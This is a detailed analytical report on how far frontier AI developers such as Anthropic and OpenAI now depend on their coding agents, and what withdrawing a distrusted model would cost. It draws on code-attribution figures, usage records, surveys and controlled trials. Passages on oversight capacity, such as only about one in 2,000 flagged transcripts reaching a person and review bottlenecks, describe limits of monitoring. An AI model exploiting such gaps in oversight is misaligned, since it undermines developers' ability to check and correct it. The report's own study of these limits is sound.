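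Even the direction of the error in survey estimates is currently uncertain. Khosravani and Mockus warn that survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. This would raise the estimates at a company that urges everyone to use AI and lower them in a workplace where colleagues disapprove of AI-written code.

### Detecting AI-written code from the code itself

Worries about under-reporting are one reason that researchers have tried to detect AI's work from the code alone. The main study is by Daniotti (2026) and three co-authors, and it is the source of the estimate that AI had written 29% of Python functions from US programmers on GitHub by the end of 2024. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts code into two groups, and ran it on about 5 million functions from public projects. (A function is a named block of code that does one job.)

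The classifier needed examples known to be written by a person or by AI. For human code, the team mainly used functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To get comparable AI code, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), names the models as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. It also reports that the team kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, so the estimate excludes smaller edits by people or AI.

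Daniotti reports that, given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one from the test examples, the classifier would rate the AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. Its average true positive rate was 0.95. Accuracy was somewhat lower on code from newer models, though retraining the classifier on their output improved it.

A classifier with even a small error rate will give the wrong share if researchers simply count the functions it flags, so the team corrected for its mistakes:

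share = (flagged − false positives) ÷ (true positives − false positives)

"Flagged" is the percentage of all functions that the classifier labels as AI-written. "True positives" is the percentage of AI-written functions it labels correctly, and "false positives" is the percentage of human-written functions it labels incorrectly. For example, if it flagged 31% of all functions, including 95% of the AI-written ones and 5% of the human-written ones, the corrected share would be (31 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or about 29%.

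The correction works only if the error rates from the test examples also hold for real code. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of human functions, the same 31% would give a share of about 25%. This could happen fairly easily, because most of the human examples date from 2018 and programmers' habits have changed since. People who read a lot of AI-written code may well start to write like it.

*AICD Bench* (2026), a test with 2 million code samples from 77 AI models in nine programming languages, found that current detectors of AI-written code perform poorly on unfamiliar languages, subject areas and model families. A simple, older statistical method was the best at telling human from AI code under these conditions, the benchmark's main task, but it still did worse than random guessing. Detectors did especially badly on code that people and AI had written together, which presumably makes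 up much of a frontier developer's codebase.

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three specialised detectors and eight general-purpose language models on code from seven AI models. Two of the specialised detectors were right exactly half the time because they labelled almost every sample as AI-written. They would put the AI-written share of a company's codebase near 100% whatever the true share was. One of the two was GPT-Sniffer, which the earlier version of Daniotti's study describes as similar in design to its own classifier. Daniotti's team trained a newer model on their own examples, so their classifier may not share this fault, but its accuracy on 2024 code doesn't show how accurate it would be on code from 2026. The general-purpose models did better in Djire's tests, though their reliability varied with the model that wrote the code and the wording of the request.

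Daniotti finds it somewhat reassuring that 29% is close to the shares claimed by Microsoft and Amazon. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because those companies weren't measuring the share of recently rewritten Python functions. A more basic limitation is that outsiders cannot run a classifier on the frontier developers' code, because nearly all of it is private.

### Anthropic's footnote, with numbers

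The footnote to Anthropic's figure of more than 80% gives two reasons, besides the exclusion of scripts, why the figure may be too low. The attribution pipeline has gaps, so it misses some of Claude's code. The lines it doesn't credit to Claude also include auto-generated code and other material that people didn't write by hand.

Anthropic's staff could type much less than the 20% of code that isn't credited to Claude. Some of that 20% comes from ordinary code generators, which are programs that produce code by fixed rules from a short specification, and some of it still comes from Claude.

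A hypothetical company shows how much difference this can make. In one month it merges 100,000 lines of code. Its system attributes 70,000 of them to an agent but misses another 5,000 that AI wrote. Ordinary code generators produce 15,000, and people type the remaining 10,000. Staff and agents also write 50,000 lines of one-off scripts that are never merged, and AI writes 49,000 of those lines.

| What the company counts | Lines credited to AI | Total lines | AI-written share |
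|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines, as matched | 70,000 | 100,000 | 70% |
| Merged lines without generated code | 70,000 | 85,000 | 82% |
| The same, with the missed AI lines restored | 75,000 | 85,000 | 88% |
| The same, plus one-off scripts | 124,000 | 135,000 | 92% |

The company could truthfully announce any of these figures. The 88% is probably the most useful one for judging how withdrawing the model would affect work on the main codebase. Code generators would keep running after the company switched its model off, so an estimate of the work people would have to take over should exclude their output. The scripts matter too, especially for research, but losing the ability to produce them quickly is a different problem from having nobody to maintain the product.

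The example assumes that every match is correct. If people had typed 3,000 of the 70,000 matched lines, the 88% would fall to 85%. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its gaps, the amount of generated code or the rate of false matches, so outsiders can't make these corrections to its figure. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that the true share is higher than the published one, which is likely but depends on false matches being rarer than missed ones.

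### What a perfect count would leave out

A company that knew for certain who had written every line still wouldn't know who had designed the changes. One engineer might spend a week working out how a new storage system should behave, then have an agent write all 2,000 lines in an afternoon. Another might ask an agent for a storage system and accept whatever it produced. AI wrote 100% of the code in both cases, but without the agent, the first engineer could carry on more slowly, while the second would first have to work out what the code was for.

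Anthropic has tried to measure this division of labour in real Claude Code sessions. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a session, sorts them into planning (such as which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (such as which files to change and what code to write), and credits each one to Claude or to the user. This comes closer to measuring dependence than counting lines does, although a session record omits anything people settled in a meeting beforehand. It may also be hard to tell who made a decision when Claude proposed a plan and the user typed "yes".

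Knowing who or what wrote a line also doesn't show whether anyone understands it. Review is supposed to help, but it doesn't always happen. Amplifying looked at 268 merged pull requests from agents in the more established public projects in the summer of 2026 and found that a human other than the author had reviewed only 44% of them. Frontier developers may be stricter with their own code, but people can approve a change without understanding it. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's report, described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

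Finally, some of the code would never have existed without AI. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do cleanup work they had long put off. If work of this sort made up 30,000 of the 75,000 lines of production code that AI writes each month at the invented company, then staff who lost access to the AI would need another way to produce the remaining 45,000 lines a month, and the 30,000 would go unwritten.

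## What internal usage records show

Besides merged code, AI developers track how long their agents run, how much computing they use, which jobs staff give them and, less reliably, whether the jobs get done. OpenAI published a report on such figures in September 2026 and a second, *The jagged frontier*, in November. In the September report, OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so its figures for researchers cover a broader group than the word suggests.

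Anthropic has published some comparable figures. METR, which independently evaluates frontier models, obtained non-public information about internal use from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Google and Meta therefore evidently have internal records too. Google's published data on accepted code suggestions describe an older way of working and can't be compared with figures for agents that run for hours.

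### Spending and running time

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily use would have cost an outside customer more than $600 at list prices. By October, that figure was $2,400, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the running time of agents also rose.

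| Measure | September report (mid-August) | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use per researcher, at list prices | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Running time of agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |

At OpenAI, the 90th percentile of daily model use per researcher is $23,000 at list prices, so a tenth of researchers use more than that. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, and its actual cost is presumably a good deal lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is misleading on both points because it describes researchers as burning "up to" $23,000 a day and running up bills.

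Spending can also rise fourfold without agents doing four times as much work. According to OpenAI, as reported by EconoTimes, the increase can reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave. A researcher who gives the same jobs to a model that costs twice as much doubles their recorded use. The median rose by 62% between September and October alone, faster than work habits usually change.

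An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time for every eight hours of human work, added up across agents that often run at the same time. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. By the November report, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

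Running time measures activity, so an agent that spends all night trying the same failed fix adds a full workday to the total, while a better model that finishes the job in ten minutes adds almost nothing. It also doesn't show how easily another model could take over. For example, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, much of the affected computing moved to other models.

Spending at the 90th percentile of researchers was about twelve times the median in August and about ten times in October. If spending even roughly tracks reliance, switching the agents off would affect some researchers far more than others, and an average would hide this. The heaviest users might include the people whose work matters most to the next model, or people running large, fairly routine batches of tests, and spending figures alone don't show which.

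### Whether agents finish the job

For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", in effect an AI agent that sorts past sessions by result. The classifier grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need for them, and judged success only where it could find evidence of the outcome. OpenAI then excluded cases with uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

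Leaving out the uncertain cases can substantially change the reported success rate. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 tasks as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain. The published success rate would be 40 out of 80, or 50%. The true rate would be 40% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 60% if they had all succeeded. The uncertain tasks probably aren't a random sample, because a crashed program leaves clear evidence of failure, while a subtly wrong analysis may leave none until someone relies on it.

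OpenAI found that task success generally rose between January and July. In the last six months the report covers, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still needed at least one human intervention.

The November figures don't continue the September series because OpenAI updated its method and counted only tasks that agents completed without help. The unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

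OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents. Such a change could alter the overall success rate even if the agents' ability at each type of task stayed the same. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users). In a simplified case with only these two types of task, the overall rate would be about 36% if monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and 52% if it made up half.

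Such a shift may well have happened. In the September report, using agents to monitor runs was among the uses that had grown notably since January. Researchers also learn which jobs an agent tends to botch and stop giving it those. This is sensible and makes agents more useful, but it doesn't improve the model.

The rate at which agents succeed unaided is also an imperfect guide to how much withdrawing them would disrupt work. Agents left alone fail at three-quarters of the serving tasks, but an engineer who corrects an agent once and then gets a working result still saves hours, and would lose that help too. Agents do most of the monitoring work alone, but ordinary alarms and a rota of people could take over some of it. So monitoring wouldn't necessarily be harder to manage without agents than serving, despite its higher success rate.

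Anthropic reports a higher success rate using a different method. A Claude model reads Claude Code sessions and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Anthropic reports a 76% success rate in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

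Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% are not directly comparable, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would need. Anthropic's method may also count some failed sessions as successes, because a user who doesn't notice a mistake won't correct it, and the judge, which comes from the same model family as the agent, could miss it too. However, Anthropic says that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. This suggests that the quality of the work is improving, though some of the decline may come from staff trusting Claude more or being too busy to check.

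### How much of the work agents lead

A success rate covers only the tasks people chose to give agents. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure, the share of all AI research and development that AI performs.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator placed them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Anthropic weighted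 the tasks by human working time, so a job that takes weeks counts for more than one that takes minutes.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

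Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May, but three months later it was leading only about a quarter of the company's research and development. It collaborated on roughly another two-thirds. In collaborative work, a person presumably still knows where the job stands and what to do next, and could continue more slowly with an older model. Where Claude leads, the supervisor might first have to reconstruct what it had been doing. If so, the rise in the share of work Claude leads, from 1% to 26% in six months, is a better indicator than the share of code of how much losing access to Claude would disrupt the work. However, Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the ratings may be too generous.

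People still choose most of the research directions. In the September report, OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research, using another scheme from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the text. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because planning takes few words. An agent can produce 50,000 words of code and test results, then suggest in one sentence that the team drop the project.

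The people OpenAI interviewed for its November report gave a more mixed picture. The Rundown AI reports that they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", a flood of careless AI output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said Codex had helped to generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.) One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

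Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better in 64% of cases in April 2026, against 51% for Anthropic's best model in November 2025. But on a separate set of 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that agents could help researchers avoid some mistakes, but that researchers with good judgement still have plenty to contribute. A developer that withdrew its model would therefore probably keep most of its ability to choose research directions, but lose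 much of its ability to follow up on them quickly.

### More code than people can review

Code merged per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. The eightfold rise began in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and sped up in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. Anthropic's June report is inconsistent about the baseline for the eightfold figure. The main text compares the present with 2024, but the introduction compares it with 2021 to 2025, which includes the first year of the rise.

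Combining the eightfold rise with the AI-written share gives a surprising result. Suppose that a typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, almost none of them by Claude, and merges 800 today. If Claude writes 80% of those, 160 lines come from elsewhere, which is more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. At 90%, the remainder would be 80 lines, somewhat less than before. (The calculation applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, so it is only rough.)

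One explanation is that Anthropic's engineers write about as much code by hand as they ever did, and Claude's code is additional. If so, the company could lose Claude and still produce roughly what it did in 2024, because its engineers have stayed in practice. The other explanation is that the lines not attributed to Claude are mostly from ordinary code generators or were written by Claude and missed by the attribution system. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review code and no longer type most of it, which favours the second explanation. One employee reported having written no code for about five months. Only the unpublished breakdown of the lines not attributed to Claude could show which explanation is right.

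Epoch AI, an outside group, estimated output per person from OpenAI's public Codex repository. For each merged pull request, it asked three frontier models how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce the change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work, although a large pull request may contain work from earlier in the week. This estimate comes closer than a count of lines to measuring how much output would be lost without the models, because it compares the work with what a person could do alone. But it depends on models' guesses, and it assumes an engineer with no AI, whereas a developer that lost its current models would probably fall back on an older one.

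The extra code has to go through review, and people can't read it eight times as fast. Anthropic explains the resulting bottleneck by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code took half the time needed for a change, and an agent makes the writing ten times faster, the whole change takes place about 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)). Writing the code instantly would only double the speed. OpenAI similarly says that in research generally, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and limit progress.

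A bottleneck in review could reduce how much output a company loses when it withdraws a model. Suppose agents produce 200 proposed changes a week, but reviewers can check only 120. If the company goes back to an older model that produces 140, it can still merge 120. If it goes back to people who can write only 50, merged output falls by more than half. The first result depends on the company still being able to check 120 changes a week. Claude also reviews code at Anthropic, so withdrawing it might reduce that number too.

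People also have limited time to oversee agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Most of the flags may well be trivial. But if Anthropic came to distrust the model and wanted people to recheck its past work, very little of that work would already have had human review.

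OpenAI may have been adding to its capacity for this kind of checking. In its November report, it classifies staff contributions by research area. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, staff who moved from other areas and the aftermath of a security incident in July. OpenAI treats the count as a rough guide to where effort went, since it doesn't record hours worked.

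### Codex outside the research teams

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's agent, Codex, is now the main AI tool in every department, including Legal and Recruiting. Until August 2025, the average employee produced less than 10% of their tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with Codex. Engineers switched first, and by December 2025 the average engineer's AI use was mostly through Codex. Legal, Finance and Recruiting followed around April 2026 but switched much faster.

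Codex now accounts for 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's staff generate with its products each week, but for the average worker the figure is "more than 85%". The first figure is higher because heavy users generate most of the tokens. For example, an engineer might generate 100,000 tokens, 99.9% of them with Codex, while a lawyer generates 1,000, 85% of them with Codex. Their average share would be about 92%, but Codex would account for 99.8% of their combined tokens. The lower figure better reflects how an ordinary employee works.

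Use has also become much heavier. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median output among active users grew 56-fold in Research, 32-fold in Customer Support, 27-fold in Engineering and 13-fold in Legal. These growth rates partly reflect how low each department's use was at the start. Agents also produce far more text than chatbots for the same request, because they write plans, run commands and check the results.

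OpenAI staff moved quickly from ChatGPT to Codex, but both products run on OpenAI's own models, so the move is little evidence of whether staff could change models. If OpenAI stopped trusting a model and withdrew it, the company would have to remove it from both products.

The best indicator of dependence in these records is that more than a quarter of the work that people in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Unlike a programmer, someone in finance who used an agent to build a small data tool may be unable to repair it without one. If the model were withdrawn, they would have to ask an engineer, and engineers would already be short of time. A company could probably leave many such tools broken for a while without much harm. Its legal and recruiting departments also have less influence over the next model than its researchers do, so a developer could reasonably withdraw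 a distrusted model from research first and from other departments later.

### Fewer questions to colleagues

OpenAI has also published some evidence that its researchers ask other people for technical help less often. The number of new posts per day has fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. OpenAI has said elsewhere that its teams now use agents to solve infrastructure problems that once required specialist support.

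The decline of office hours at OpenAI suggests the same thing, but only one team stopped its sessions, and OpenAI says it did so to concentrate on other improvements to its systems. The specialists still work there, and falling demand presumably made it easier to give them other work.

This is more direct evidence of dependence than any token count, because how much losing the models would disrupt work depends on what staff could use instead, and those alternatives are shrinking. A public answer in a help channel stays there for the next person with the same problem. When an agent gives the answer in a private session, nobody adds it to the channel, and after a year or two of infrastructure changes, the channel's old answers are out of date. New staff may never learn which colleague to ask.

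An Anthropic employee described a similar change at work. Small requests for help used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness" between colleagues. Claude is faster and leaves no debt, but the employee saw each request to it as a lost chance to work with someone. This is one person's impression, mostly about companionship, but people who stop helping colleagues with their scripts also know less about what those scripts do.

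If the agents were withdrawn, the severity of the problem would depend on how fast human help could return. A team could reopen its office hours within a week, but the questions would come back all at once, and probably in greater numbers than before. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026 since it began tracking them in January 2025. It notes that the rise is correlated with the use of Codex and that its computing power has also grown. If people tried to keep running that many experiments without agents, they would have more failures to ask about than in 2025, and the specialists who used to answer would have other jobs. Running experiments at a slower pace would ease the problem but would give up some of the output that the agents had made possible.

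The help channel may be quieter because the infrastructure has become more reliable, or because people ask for help in private messages, which OpenAI's check wouldn't necessarily have caught. Neither explanation seems likely to account for the whole decline, since it coincided with a surge in agent use and with staff reports that agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting.

### From usage to loss

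None of these records shows how much output would be lost without the agents. Spending and running time measure inputs, while lines of code and numbers of experiments measure the volume of work. OpenAI's November report lists the last two under "outputs", but they don't measure how useful the code or experiments were.

OpenAI asked 101 people a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, which comes closer to measuring the effect of losing them. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount or, alternatively, 30% of its computing power.

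Taken literally, this means that a team of ten without frontier agents would be about as productive as a team of six with them. If output rose in proportion to headcount, losing the agents would reduce a team's output by 40%, not counting any disruption from the changeover. The implied loss is probably smaller, because the six who remained would each have more computing power and could drop the least valuable projects. The interpretation also depends on what respondents imagined using instead. A 40% loss is large if they assumed they would still have last year's agents, but surprisingly small if they pictured working with no agents at all, given that they run several at a time. Giving up colleagues is also easier in a survey than in practice.

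METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the models that the work produces. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' benchmark results on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

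These numbers allow a rough calculation. The speed-up is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's contribution, progress would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of some 38%. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, which would give losses of about 18% and 53% if AI's part stayed at 80%. The fallback in this calculation is the help that Anthropic's staff had from AI in 2024 and 2025, since the old rate already included it. Losing all AI would cost more. (The estimate lands close to OpenAI's 40%, but the two measure different things at different companies, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.)

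METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and faster progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR, which saw that evidence, reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also considerably uncertain about what it meant.

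## Surveys and experiments on working with and without AI

METR's estimate for Anthropic compares the company with its own past, when much besides AI was different. A cleaner comparison would take similar people or similar tasks and allow AI for only some of them. Researchers have run a few such experiments, almost all outside the frontier developers. Inside those companies, the evidence comes mostly from asking staff how much they would get done without AI.

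### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. They also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, such as building dashboards and running exploratory experiments. Multiplying 59% by 27% suggests that about 16% of their work would have stopped if they had lost Claude, while other work would have continued more slowly.

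Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, begins by asking for the respondent's name, and employees may be reluctant to tell their company that they don't find its product useful. About half the respondents answered a general call on internal chat channels. The rest were among 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied. People with strong feelings about Claude, good or bad, were probably more likely to answer. But merged pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, so a gain of around 50% was at least plausible.

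Anthropic's next large poll, in March 2026, produced a much higher estimate. The company asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Taken literally, this means they would lose about three-quarters of their output without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was lower. METR (2026) notes that the poll was run on the chat service Slack, and that the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had covered fewer than 20 people each.

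METR had criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited a staff survey in support. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was little evidence either way, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

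The fourfold figure met with similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the figure, if true, would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. It asks Anthropic to say what the company believes about the gain and why, and to say so if it thinks its staff were mostly reporting a general impression. It also favors having a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders.

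For its autumn assessment, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys over 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier rate, but this estimate is very uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

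Anthropic's own estimate for the company is also well below four. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, the company gave a central estimate just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

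These figures may be consistent with the poll. A researcher could produce four times as much while the company's research went only twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computing power and some of the extra output may be worth little. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it.

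### Faster work and more valuable work

People can accurately judge how fast AI is and still overestimate what it adds to their work. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys imagine doing all of their current tasks by hand, when they would drop many of those tasks without AI.

Suppose an engineer spends a 40-hour week on a new feature and a dashboard. With AI, the feature takes 30 hours and the dashboard 10. By hand, they would take 45 and 75 hours, or 120 altogether, so the engineer could truthfully report working three times as fast. But without AI, the engineer would skip the dashboard, because it isn't worth 75 hours, and finish 40/45, or 89%, of the feature by the end of the week. If the dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the feature, AI has raised the value of the week's work from 0.89 to 1.2 features, an increase of 35%.

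Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked three questions about value, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

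Of the two measures, value is closer to what a company would lose without a model, because the company wouldn't have to replace work that hardly mattered. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains in the past. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

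In a smaller study, METR (2026) used records of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff had saved in January 2026. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on tasks they did with the agent. METR regards these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower, partly because doing some tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

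The 349 respondents also said how much money they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, with a median of 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. An employee also has little reason to pay for a tool that mostly benefits the employer.

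### Programmers who would not work without AI

An early randomized trial by METR is the main reason to be careful with these self-reports. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster, as Fortune reported. They overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they must have believed it had saved them around a fifth of their time.

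Today's models are far better, so the slowdown METR measured is now mostly of historical interest, but it still matters that the developers in the study didn't notice it. Anthropic has pointed out that its engineers avoid giving Claude the kinds of tasks those developers did badly on, such as work that requires a lot of unwritten knowledge about a large codebase. This is a good reason to expect a real productivity gain at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that its staff are any better at estimating the size of that gain.

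METR began a second trial in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out AI having no effect.

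Reluctance to work without AI had distorted the sample. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some also did not finish some of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

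Leaving even one task out of a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on them. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 with AI, a saving of 52%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

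Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably too low. There were other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. A developer who is willing to spend two hours on a task with AI might never have considered it worth 20 hours without it, in which case the time saved exaggerates the value gained.

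The same reluctance is evidence of dependence. METR (2026) was paying people to do tasks they had chosen, in projects they already worked on, and the median participant had ten years' experience. These developers could program without AI, but many no longer wanted to. METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour was part of the reason, but in interviews and surveys the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

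Participants in a voluntary study can easily refuse to work without AI, but a frontier developer could tell its staff to manage without a model, and they would presumably complain and then comply. The unfinished tasks suggest that staff would do some jobs at nearly the usual speed and quietly put off others. A manager would have to make sure that the delayed jobs didn't include important ones such as security fixes.

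### Adoption across 718 firms

Trials with individuals also don't show how much a whole company gains. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this using records of code changes, assigned tasks and calendar events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, which allowed a "staggered difference-in-differences" analysis. This method compares the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that haven't yet. If code output rose from 100 to 140 in the first group and from 100 to 110 in the second, the estimated effect would be 40 − 10 = 30.

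Chen and Stratton found that adopting coding agents raised the number of lines of code added by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, mostly for code completion, had smaller effects. But neither kind of tool significantly increased finished work, measured by the number of tasks and projects that firms marked as complete. For agents, they could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Using a statistical model, they also found no evidence that the tasks had become larger.

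Much of the extra code was held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. If the same happened in reverse, a firm that gave up its agents would lose much less finished work than code. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in employment and could rule out a drop of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. Most of the people who would have to take the work back were therefore still at the firms.

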